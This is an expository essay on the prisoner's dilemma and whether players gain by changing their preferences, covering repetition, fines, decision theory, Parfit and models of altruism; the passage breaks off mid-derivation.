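# Whether players in a prisoner's dilemma gain by changing their own preferences

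## The prisoner's dilemma and the conditions that make cooperation rational

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players. Each has a move that is better for them whatever the other does, but if both make that move, both end up worse off than if neither had. It is the standard model of people who would gain by cooperating but fail to, and economists, biologists and moral philosophers have all used it. Some of them have asked whether the players would do better if they had different preferences. Two players who wanted to cooperate would do so, and both would end up better off than two ordinary players. It is much less obvious whether anyone has reason, given their current preferences, to become such a player.

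Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists. A prosecutor puts two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is called cooperating, meaning with the other prisoner, and confessing is called defecting.

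*Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Macintosh 1991) gives the outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, with higher numbers for shorter prison sentences. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (4). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (2), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating against a defector (1). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

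If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting therefore *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning that Row does better by defecting whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and each gets 2. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of moves where neither player could do better by changing move alone. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3. Switching to it would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, but both players would have to change their moves.

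The argument requires Row to know only her own payoffs, not Column's character, intelligence or plans. With these numbers, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Talking beforehand does not help, because even if the two prisoners agree to cooperate, Macintosh points out that each still wants the shortest possible sentence afterwards, so neither has any reason to keep the agreement. Moving in turn does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has nothing to gain by returning it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and withholds his help, so both lose their harvests.

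### What the numbers measure

The payoffs in the table are utilities. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. The dominance argument uses only this ranking. Bonanno, in the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), warns against treating numbers that only rank outcomes as measurements, since 4, 3, 2, 1 records the same ranking as 100, 5, 0, −25. The thresholds below compare the sizes of gains and losses, so they need numbers that also reflect how the player would choose between gambles. If the numbers are used this way, a player with utilities 4, 3, 2, 1 is indifferent between getting 3 for certain and tossing a fair coin for 4 or 2.

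A player's utilities depend on her preferences, so they can't be read directly off prison sentences or sums of money. Bonanno's example is the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each takes $50,000. If only one steals, that player takes $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never yields less money than splitting, but this makes it the rational choice only for a player who cares about nothing except her own winnings. Suppose Sarah likes the even split best, and would rather her opponent take all the money than have neither of them get any. Then she does better to split whatever he does. Bonanno calls the players, moves and outcomes, without the preferences, a *game-frame*. Adding the players' preferences turns the frame into a game, so the same frame with different preferences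 is a different game.

A player whose utility function changes is, strictly speaking, playing a new game. If Row comes to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting Column, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so her cooperation doesn't show that it is rational to cooperate in one. One can still score the outcome as 4, 3, 2 or 1 by her original preferences. That score is the natural measure for a player deciding whether to change her preferences, because the original ones are the only ones she has when she decides.

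The same distinction matters for interpreting experiments. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experimental study of people playing against robots, notes that subjects sometimes cooperate even in one-shot dilemmas. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many laboratories. Among subjects who had already played six games, between 5% and 42% cooperated in one-shot dilemmas, depending on the monetary stakes. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, but others probably disliked taking the larger sum at a stranger's expense, and for them the game in utilities was not a prisoner's dilemma.

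Caring about the other player does not always remove the dilemma, however. Suppose each player's utility is two thirds her own material payoff plus one third the other's. If the material payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 7 against −2 when one player exploits the other, the utilities are 4 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. These utilities already include each player's concern for the other, yet the material gain from exploitation is large enough that each still does better by defecting. The dilemma becomes impossible only when both players give equal weight to both payoffs, because each outcome then has the same utility for both of them.

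Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in his essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. He complains that the usual story requires readers to pretend to be selfish, which most people cannot do, so he replaces the second prisoner with a machine from another universe that cares only about how many paperclips exist there. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that cures it can also make paperclips. If both sides cooperate, humanity saves two billion people and the machine gains two paperclips. If only humanity defects, it saves three billion and the machine gets nothing. If only the machine defects, nobody is saved and it gains three paperclips. If both defect, humanity saves one billion people and the machine gains one paperclip. (Counted in billions of lives, humanity's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the running example with 1 subtracted throughout.) Few people will feel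 that fairness to the machine is worth a billion lives. Humanity would therefore defect out of concern for others, but if the machine also defects, humanity saves one billion people instead of the two billion it would have saved through mutual cooperation.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment that payoffs are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate, and that most textbooks and lecturers already get this right. Yudkowsky did not dispute this definition of payoffs, but answered that students do not absorb it from a story about jail.

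### Repetition

Players with exactly these utilities can still have good reason to cooperate if their situation includes something the payoff table leaves out. The best-studied example is the prospect of playing again.

Suppose the two play round after round, and let δ, the *discount factor*, be the number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round she has to wait for it. (A probability δ that another round will follow does the same work.) Column adopts a strategy that game theorists call Grim: he cooperates until Row defects once, and from then on he defects forever. If Row always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1−δ) in total. If she defects now, she gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

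δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (4−3)/(4−2) = 1/2.

At exactly 1/2, both totals are 6. By defecting, Row gains T−R = 1 today and loses R−P = 1 in every later round, so cooperation is rational only if the later rounds, after discounting, are together worth at least one full round. Column's threat to defect forever is also credible, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone.

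This works only if no round is known to be the last. In a known final round the players face a one-shot game and defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. It requires each player to be very confident about what the other will do. Even a small suspicion that a partner will irrationally return favours can make it rational to cooperate for most of a long game. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a more radical way out, a solution concept that can sustain full cooperation over a finite horizon if the punishment rounds reduce payoffs enough. In that model a player follows Grim with the same probability at every point in the game, so nobody can follow it until the last round and then drop it. This restriction rules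 out the last-round defection that starts the backward induction, so it will not persuade a player who is free to choose again in the last round.

Meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at any value of δ. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, which cover 2,415 subjects, only 49% of players in their seventh game cooperated in the first round when δ met the threshold, against 14% when it did not. More players did not cooperate partly because they feared being the only cooperator. A player who thinks her partner is equally likely to follow Grim or to always defect should cooperate only if δ is at least (T−R+P−S)/(T−S), which is 2/3 for the running example. When experimenters made the loss from lone cooperation very large, hardly anyone cooperated, even with δ well above the lower threshold.

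### An enforced fine

A court or some other outside power can also remove the temptation to defect. If it takes F units of utility from anyone who defects, a defector gets T−F against a cooperator and P−F against another defector. Cooperating becomes the dominant move when F exceeds both T−R and P−S. Both differences are 1 in the running example, so any fine above 1 is enough. With a fine of 1.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 2.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets 0.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the threat of the fine deters both players, the court never has to collect it. The fine has to be reasonably certain as well as large. If the court catches only half of all defectors, it must take more than 2 from each one it catches.

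The two differences need not be equal in other games. If F is larger than T−R but smaller than P−S, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one, and each player wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. It is a much milder problem than a prisoner's dilemma because players who trust each other can solve it, but cooperation then depends partly on that trust.

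*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists legal systems among the institutions that help people and machines cooperate, alongside commitments that stop a party from backing out of an arrangement. Some of these commitments, such as programs that read each other's code, need no court. A legal fine changes the outcome of defecting but not the player's preferences, since she ranks defecting with a fine and defecting without one as she always would have. If she instead acquired a sense of guilt equivalent to the fine, she would make the same choices because her utility function had changed, while the outcomes stayed the same.

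### When one choice is evidence of the other

The remaining route to cooperation is the most disputed. Suppose the players think so much alike that each treats her own choice as a sign of what the other will choose. Let p be the probability that their choices match, whichever way Row decides. Given that Row cooperates, she can expect pR + (1−p)S, and given that she defects, pP + (1−p)T. Cooperating comes out at least as well when

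p ≥ (T−S)/((T−S)+(R−P)) = 3/(3+1) = 3/4.

At p = 3/4, cooperating and defecting both have an expected payoff of 2.5. Cooperating costs Row 1, and Column's cooperation is worth 2 to her. So for cooperating to do at least as well as defecting, Column must be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when Row cooperates than when she defects, for instance 75% rather than 25%.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived an equivalent threshold for a game with much more lopsided stakes. Each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other doesn't take their $1,000. If value is proportional to money, the players' choices need to match with a probability of only slightly more than 50.05%, so a faint resemblance between the players would be enough.

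Whether any of this is a reason to cooperate depends on one's theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theorists rate an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it, so they think a player who meets the threshold above should cooperate. Causal decision theorists rate an act by what it brings about. Row's choice may be evidence about Column's but has no effect on it, so they hold Column's probability of cooperating, q, fixed while comparing Row's options. Defecting then gains Row q(T−R) + (1−q)(P−S), which in the running example is 1 for every q. This is the dominance argument again, and it holds however similar the players are. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, thought it rational to defect even when the players are certain that they will decide alike.

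The evidentialist's case for cooperating is strongest when the other player is an exact copy. Heighn, on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a version with a psychological twin in which mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection pays $1,000 each. Two causal decision theorists who know that they reason identically both defect, and each leaves with $1,000. To the evidentialist, this looks like a refutation of causal decision theory. The causal theorist answers that each twin would have had $1,000 less by cooperating, given what the other in fact did, and that a situation can reward people for being irrational without making irrationality wise. Lewis argued that this is the same dispute as the one over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in one box if it foresaw that the agent would leave behind a second box containing a thousand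 dollars, and has otherwise left the first box empty. Philosophers remain divided over that problem. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes, as causal theorists recommend, and about 20% would take only the first.

Oesterheld sides against the causal theorists, but he doubts that the correlation between people is often strong enough to matter in ordinary life. One reason is that evidence about the other player tends to crowd out the evidence in one's own choice. He imagines a game by post with twenty similar players, where a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the replies tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her decision can now tell her almost nothing new about theirs, and even an evidential theorist who updates on the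 news would defect. She would defect just the same if the postal worker had predicted that all the others would cooperate. (Oesterheld adds that a player who could settle on cooperating before hearing any prediction may have reason to do so.)

### The case that remains

Partial incentives add up, so a player, at least if she is an evidentialist, can have enough reason to cooperate even when each incentive falls short of its own threshold. A fine of 0.5 makes up half of what she loses by cooperating, and a 25-point rise in the other player's chance of cooperating makes up the other half. The hard case is therefore one where these incentives are missing or too weak even in combination. The players meet only once, no one punishes defection, and either neither has reason to treat her own choice as a sign of the other's, or both are causal decision theorists, who don't count such a sign as a reason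 to cooperate.

In that case defecting is the maximising choice for both players, so each gets 2 when each could have had 3. Since nothing in the circumstances helps them cooperate, Macintosh argues that their preferences are the obstacle, because rational players cannot make and keep an agreement to cooperate while they rank the outcomes in this order. He therefore asks whether it is rational to keep ranking them that way.

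## Why both players could want both to change, though neither gains by changing alone

Whether it is rational to change one's preferences depends first on who would gain from the change. The case for changing can be set out as a short argument about two players with the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1:

1. With their original preferences, both players defect and each gets 2.
2. Each would rather have 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.
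3. There is a pair of utility functions with which both players would cooperate.
4. Neither player minds having different preferences, as long as the game goes well by the original ones.

So by her original preferences, each player would rather both later selves had that pair of utility functions than kept the original ones.

One example shows that such a pair exists. Suppose each player comes to care equally about both payoffs, so that her new utility is their sum. If Column cooperates, the sum is 6 when Row cooperates and 5 when she defects. If Column defects, the sum is 5 when Row cooperates and 4 when she defects. Row therefore cooperates whatever she expects Column to do, and Column cooperates for the same reason. Each then gets 3 by her original preferences.

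The premise that players don't mind changing is easier to doubt, since people often care about what sort of person they are. But players needn't be wholly indifferent. If the change itself lowers a player's payoff by c, measured by her original preferences, she still gains overall from a joint change as long as c is less than R−P, which is 1 here.

Macintosh reports a similar observation that the economist Amartya Sen made in 1974. If both players acted as if they had more moral preferences, both would do better by the preferences they really have. Sen concluded that people should socialise each other into having such preferences, or into acting as if they had them. This is advice to a society, and a single player deciding alone whether to become more moral is in a different position.

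Suppose Row could press a button that made both players care equally about both payoffs. She should press it, because she would get 3 instead of 2. A button that changed only Column would be even better for her, because he would cooperate while she defected, and she would get 4. But she shouldn't press a button that changed only herself, because she would cooperate while Column defected, and she would get 1. Even if Column had already changed, pressing that button would lower her payoff from 4 to 3.

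It is easy to run together three claims about what the players want:

- Each player prefers that both change rather than that neither does.
- Each player prefers most of all that only the other one changes.
- Each player prefers to change whatever the other does.

With this kind of altruism, each player prefers both changing to neither changing, and likes it best when only the other changes. But in this example, each does worse by changing, whatever the other does. If we hold Column's preferences fixed, Row gets 3 rather than 4 by changing when Column has changed, and 1 rather than 2 when Column has not. The argument that Row should change because both players would be better off if they both changed compares 3 with 2, the outcomes when both change and when neither does, so it doesn't show that she should change on her own. The argument that she should cooperate because both would be better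 off if they both cooperated fails for the same reason.

### Choosing between selfishness and altruism

In *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Panchekha treats the problem as two games in a row. In the first, each player chooses a utility function, aiming to maximize their original one. In the second, they play the prisoner's dilemma, each aiming to maximize the function they chose. Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues study a general version of this set-up in *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, and call the preferences a player adopts for the second game a "persona".

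Suppose that in the first game each player must either keep her selfish preferences or become an unconditional altruist, who prefers to cooperate whatever the other player does. The table shows the payoffs, measured by the players' original preferences, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column becomes an altruist | Column stays selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Row becomes an altruist** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row stays selfish** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

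Two altruists cooperate and get 3 each, while two selfish players defect and get 2 each. When an altruist meets a selfish player, the altruist cooperates and gets 1, and the selfish player defects and gets 4. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, with "become an altruist" in place of "cooperate" and "stay selfish" in place of "defect". Staying selfish is the dominant choice, so both players stay selfish and get 2 each.

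Like cooperating in the original game, changing lowers Row's payoff by 1, however likely Column is to change too. Changing lowers Row's payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, because this requires only that T > R and P > S, which are true of all such games.

A promise to change is no better than a promise to cooperate, because neither player has a reason to keep it. Letting the players first choose the preferences by which they will choose their preferences doesn't help either, since the option of becoming altruistic would still give the same four results. In *Moral Prisoners*, Panchekha argues that such an extra round is never worth having, because any utility function a player could reach in two steps was already available in one.

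Row gains nothing by showing Column that she has changed, even if he can read her preferences perfectly before he moves. If he is selfish, he defects against her, since 4 is better than 3. If he is an altruist, he cooperates with her, as he would have done anyway. Neither kind of player makes his move depend on Row's preferences. It also makes no difference if Column sees Row's new preferences before he chooses his own, because he gets 3 by becoming an altruist too and 4 by staying selfish. As Macintosh puts it, if the other player hasn't changed, he can exploit me, and if he has, I would have done better not to change, so that I could exploit him.

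Visible preferences help players a great deal in some other games. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that where people need to trust each other, it can be a great advantage to be known as someone who blushes. Even unconditional altruism can benefit the altruist. In one of the games that Wolpert and colleagues analyse, Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. A selfish Column always chooses right, Row's best reply is up, and each gets 1. If Column visibly becomes a "saint", who cares only about Row's payoff, he always chooses left. Row's best reply is then down, which gives her 3 and him 2. Column's payoff doubles because Row responds to his new preferences by switching from up to down. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would not switch, because defecting is his best reply whatever the other player does.

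The details of the altruism also matter. Wolpert and colleagues consider another prisoner's dilemma, with T, R, P and S equal to 6, 5, 4 and 0, in which a player can become "charitable" by valuing the average of the two players' payoffs. This is the change described earlier, with the average in place of the sum. A charitable player facing a defector gets a utility of 3 by cooperating (the average of 0 and 6) and 4 by defecting, so she defects. Facing a cooperator, she gets 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she cooperates. A charitable player and a selfish one therefore both defect and get 4 each, as two selfish players would, whereas two charitable players can cooperate and get 5 each. A player loses nothing by becoming charitable if the other stays selfish, and gains if the other becomes charitable too and they cooperate. Each player also no longer does best by being the only one who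 hasn't changed.

So caring equally about both players makes the choice of preferences a prisoner's dilemma in one game but not in the other. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who cares equally about both cooperates even with someone who exploits her, because the two players' average payoff is 2.5 if she cooperates with a defector and 2 if she defects too. In general, she does this whenever T+S is greater than 2P. The choice of preferences is then a prisoner's dilemma because a player who changes keeps cooperating with one who hasn't.

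### Parfit on what each does and what we do

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) is the most influential discussion of what such cases show about rationality. Parfit argues there against the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever will be best for herself. Someone successfully follows a theory, as he defines it, when she does the available act that best achieves the aim the theory gives her. He calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each will achieve that aim less well than if nobody had. The self-interest theory meets this definition in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players get 2 each if both successfully follow it and 3 each if neither does.

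"Directly" means that the harm comes from the acts themselves. Parfit separately discusses the case of a person whose life goes worse because she is always disposed to pursue her own interests. "Collectively" is needed because the self-interest theory can't be directly self-defeating for one person. If she does the available act that is best for her, she can't make things worse for herself by doing it.

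The problem can arise even without selfishness, when a theory gives different people different aims. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, argued that ordinary morality has this structure because it gives people special duties to those close to them, such as their own children. Suppose the numbers in the running example measure how well each player's child does. Each parent can then do more for her own child by defecting, but when both defect, each child gets 2 instead of 3. Two selfish players who became devoted parents of this kind would have changed their preferences but would still be in the dilemma. Consequentialism, which judges acts by how good their outcomes are for everyone, gives all agents the same aims and so can't be directly self-defeating in this way.

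Parfit notes that pure altruists, who give no weight to their own interests, can also all end up worse off. Suppose each of two people can either give herself a benefit of 3 or give the other a benefit of 1. Two pure altruists each give the 1, so each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had looked after themselves. Each also fails by her own altruistic standard, since the person she cares about has 1 instead of 3. When Parfit recommends altruism as a solution, he means *sufficient* altruism, whose limiting case is equal concern for everyone, oneself included.

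Parfit distinguishes political from psychological solutions to the practical problem. Political solutions change people's situation, either by making the selfish choice impossible, as inescapable taxes do, or by attaching rewards or penalties to people's choices. Psychological solutions change the people themselves. For example, each soldier may be safer running away, though more of them die if all run than if none do. Shooting deserters would be a political solution. The solution would be psychological if the soldiers came to prefer death to dishonour, and so stood their ground without the threat. Parfit thinks the most important psychological solutions are moral. People might become trustworthy, reluctant to free-ride on others' efforts, sufficiently altruistic, or Kantians, who do only what they could rationally will everyone to do.

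These motives work even where it would be hard to enforce a rule, such as by catching and fining everyone who fails to help a stranger. People who want to help don't need the threat of a fine. Political solutions also need someone to bring them about, and in a large group each person would benefit from the new law or institution whether or not she had worked for it. Trying to escape the dilemma therefore creates another of the same kind, as choosing between selfishness and altruism did for Row and Column.

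The psychological solutions would seem to face this trouble too, since the moral motives have to be introduced somehow. Parfit answers that these motives already exist, and we only need to make them stronger and more widespread. That seems right about actual societies, which have never consisted of purely selfish people. But it doesn't help Row and Column, who start out selfish and would have to acquire these motives for selfish reasons.

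Even a successful moral solution may leave a theoretical problem. Parfit thinks that what is good for a person depends partly on her motives, so someone who has become moral may no longer be worse off for cooperating, in which case the dilemma no longer exists. But she may instead cooperate for moral reasons while knowing that it is worse for her. Parfit calls this second kind of solution *self-denying*. It leaves everyone better off, yet according to the self-interest theory everyone who takes part acts irrationally.

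Parfit doesn't think the self-interest theory is refuted by the fact that a group of cooperators does better than a group of egoists. He imagines the cooperators telling the egoists that they do better "even in self-interested terms". The egoists reply that each cooperator could have done better still by defecting, and that the cooperators' advantage comes from being among other cooperators, whereas "in our group, there are no fools". In the running example, a cooperator among cooperators gets 3, which is more than an egoist among egoists gets but less than the 4 she could have had. Parfit concludes that the cooperators together do better for each of them, though each does worse for herself than she could. The self-interest theory applies to everyone, but it is a theory of what each individual has reason to do, and he sees no reason why it must also succeed for the group.

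Parfit adds that if people were choosing a code to teach in schools, the self-interested choice would be some version of morality. Teaching that code would change both players. An egoist can consistently vote for everyone to become moral and still see no reason to become moral if everyone else stays as they are.

Parfit was not defending selfishness, since he rejected the self-interest theory on other grounds. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) describes one of his counterexamples, in which someone who knows all the facts and is thinking clearly chooses a painful death to save several other people. The choice is worse for him, but it is hard to see why it must be irrational.

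### The case against self-defeating theories

Many philosophers think that a theory is defective if people who follow it end up worse off by its own standard. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen among them. Fullhart disagrees, but he reconstructs two general arguments for their view.

One objection is that a theory like the self-interest theory is inconsistent. On that theory, Row and Column each ought to defect. But each gets more if both cooperate than if both defect, so it seems they ought not both to defect. In that case, at least one person does something wrong whatever happens. Fullhart replies that the judgments concern different sets of options. When Row asks what she ought to do, Column's choice is part of her circumstances. When the question is what the two of them ought to do, his choice is one of the things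 to be decided. The theory can therefore answer the two questions differently without contradicting itself.

The other argument is that, even if both answers are correct, Row can't act on both, so the theory fails to guide her. Fullhart compares the answers to advice from two people with the same values. The adviser who recommends mutual cooperation treats Row as if she could pick the outcome 3, 3 over the outcome 2, 2, but she chooses only her own move. The adviser who recommends defecting takes this into account, and Row should listen to the one who leaves less out. The same goes for her choice of preferences, since "both become altruists" is not one of her options.

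Fullhart supports this with a case in which 100,000 people live under a dictatorship that controls them with electric bracelets. The bracelets suddenly stop working, and the citizens have no time to talk. If everyone takes theirs off and revolts, they will overthrow the government, but anyone who takes hers off when some others don't will face years of torture and then execution. It would be best for all of them if everyone revolted, yet each should keep her bracelet on, because somebody is sure to lose their nerve. Fullhart acknowledges that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, since each citizen would gladly revolt if she could count on the rest. But this difference strengthens the argument, because if the best joint plan gives no reason to act even to people who would all carry it out if sure of each other, it is hard to see how it could give one to Row, who would still rather defect if she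 knew that Column would cooperate.

The critics have a stronger argument when one person's preferences change over time. Fullhart discusses an example, adapted from Parfit, of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent right-winger at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make that age's donation, whatever he does at the other. If he acts on his current preferences each time, he spends $100,000 on donations that cancel out, though at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both.

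A believer in self-interest might say that doing badly over time refutes the view that people should simply act on their present aims. Parfit points out that doing badly as a group should then refute the self-interest theory too. If she answers that her theory was never meant to guarantee success for groups, someone who acts on his present aims can answer that his was never meant to guarantee success over a lifetime. So she can defend her theory against the charge of collective self-defeat, but only by giving up one of the standard arguments for prudence.

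Macintosh blames the players' preferences rather than the theory of rationality. To support this, he has to show that a player gains by changing her own preferences, whatever the other player's preferences are. He agrees that unconditional altruism doesn't meet this requirement, so he looks for preferences that would lead a player to cooperate only with people who cooperate because she has those preferences.

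## Which utility functions would lead to cooperation

To avoid the fate of the unconditional altruist, a player needs preferences that lead her to cooperate with some people and defect against others. Economists and philosophers have proposed several. They are easiest to compare by working out what each makes a player do when she expects cooperation and when she expects defection.

### Degrees of altruism

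Suppose Row's utility is her own payoff plus *a* times Column's. If *a* is 0 she is selfish, and if *a* is 1 she cares equally about both players. (Adding the two payoffs only makes sense if they are on a common scale, such as money or months in prison.)

If Column cooperates, Row's utility is R + aR when she cooperates and T + aS when she defects. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

a ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

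If Column defects, her utility is S + aT when she cooperates and P + aP when she defects, so cooperating is at least as good when

a ≥ (P−S)/(T−P).

The top of each fraction is what Row gives up by cooperating, and the bottom is what Column gains from it. In the running example, she gives up 1 and he gains 2 whether he cooperates or defects, so both thresholds are 1/2. An altruist with *a* below 1/2 always defects, and one with *a* above 1/2 always cooperates. No value of *a* would make her cooperate with cooperators but defect against defectors.

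In other prisoner's dilemmas, the two cutoffs differ. Hashidate (2026) also derives these cutoffs in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, and interprets T−R as the strength of temptation and P−S as the fear of exploitation. The cutoff for cooperating with a cooperator is the lower of the two when fear is greater than temptation, and the higher when temptation is greater. The table shows how this affects a moderate altruist.

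| T, R, P, S | Least *a* for cooperating with a cooperator | Least *a* for cooperating with a defector | Behaviour at a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Indifferent in both cases |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Defects against cooperators, cooperates with defectors |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 | Cooperates with cooperators, defects against defectors |

In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a player with a = 1/2 gets a utility of 5 from exploiting the other player, 4.5 from mutual cooperation, 2.5 from being exploited and 1.5 from mutual defection. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one player exploits the other, and the original payoffs are then 5 and 0. The exploited player would have had 1 if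 both had stayed selfish. She puts up with it because giving up 1 raises the other player's payoff by 4. (There is also an equilibrium where each cooperates with probability 2/3. It gives each player an average of about 2.56 by the original payoffs, which is better than 1 but less than the 3 from reliable cooperation.)

The same degree of altruism works much better with payoffs of 5, 4, 3, 0. The utilities are now 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting, 4.5 for mutual defection and 2.5 for being exploited. This is a stag hunt, also called an *assurance game*. A player should cooperate only if she thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate.

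*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) names the four kinds of player that can result: unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, conditional cooperators and conditional defectors. The conditional defector is the player from the game of chicken, who cooperates with the selfish and defects against altruists. The paper gives weight 1−δ to a player's own payoff and δ to the other's, so its thresholds are written differently, as (T−R)/(T−S) and (P−S)/(T−S). Both are 1/3 in the running example, which is the same condition as a = 1/2, since the other player's payoff counts half as much as one's own in either case.

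Making mutual cooperation an equilibrium is easier than making it the only one. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) measures the smallest share of the players' total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff for some equilibrium to maximise that total. In the running example, the whole total must be added. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, a third is enough, but mutual defection, which doesn't maximise the total, remains an equilibrium whatever share is added. To cooperate with a defector in this second game, a player would have to give the other's payoff more than one and a half times the weight of her own, and adding a share of the total never gives it more weight than her own.

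These results also depend on the formula for altruism. Suppose Row multiplies her own payoff by Column's payoff raised to the power *a*, instead of adding them. The thresholds then become ratios of logarithms, like those in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026). In the running example, she cooperates with a cooperator if *a* is at least (log T − log R)/(log R − log S), or about 0.26, but with a defector only if *a* is at least 1. At *a* = 1/2 she is a conditional cooperator, which she could never be under the additive formula. The multiplicative formula requires payoffs with a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to all four payoffs changes its thresholds but not the additive ones. It therefore suits money better than utilities.

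### Sen's two orderings

In the 1974 paper that Macintosh takes as his starting point, Sen described moral players by the order in which they rank the four outcomes, without a formula. Write C for cooperating and D for defecting, with the player's own move first, so that DC means that she defects while the other cooperates. From best to worst, the three rankings are:

- Selfish: DC, CC, DD, CD.
- Assurance: CC, DC, DD, CD.
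- Other-regarding: CC, CD, DC, DD.

The assurance ordering is the selfish ordering with the top two outcomes swapped. A player with this ordering would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him, but she still defects if she expects him to defect. The other-regarding player ranks both outcomes in which she cooperates above both in which she defects, so she cooperates whatever she expects the other player to do.

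With payoffs of 4, 3, 2, 1, an additive altruist has Sen's other-regarding ordering when *a* is between 1 and 2. Sen's other-regarding player therefore cares more about the other player than about herself, and would rather be exploited than exploit him. Cooperation does not require this much altruism. An altruist with *a* between 1/2 and 1 would rather exploit than be exploited, but she still cooperates every time.

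A player who follows Sen's advice to act *as if* she had more moral preferences chooses by the assurance or other-regarding ordering but still ranks outcomes selfishly. What is good for her can then differ from what her choices suggest she prefers. Sen also suggested that morality could be a ranking of the orderings. On this view, a moral person might have a selfish ordering but prefer not to act on it.

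Sen had already separated the two kinds of problem in 1967, in work on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, describes Sen's two many-player games. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma. In the "assurance problem", a player does best to cooperate if all the others do, and to defect otherwise. Hammond thinks a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem, because universal cooperation then becomes an equilibrium. In a large group, that equilibrium can still be fragile. If a player faces 100 others and each is independently 99% likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them cooperate is only about 37%.

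### How sure a conditional cooperator must be

An ordering shows that an assurance player wants to match the other player's move, but we need numbers to work out how confident she has to be before she cooperates. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose AI agents to act for them, and it uses a simple utility function for conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator gets the ordinary payoffs, plus a bonus *b* when both players cooperate. The bonus must be large enough that R + b > T, or she would still rather exploit a cooperator.

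Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. If she cooperates, she can expect q(R+b) + (1−q)S. If she defects, she can expect qT + (1−q)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

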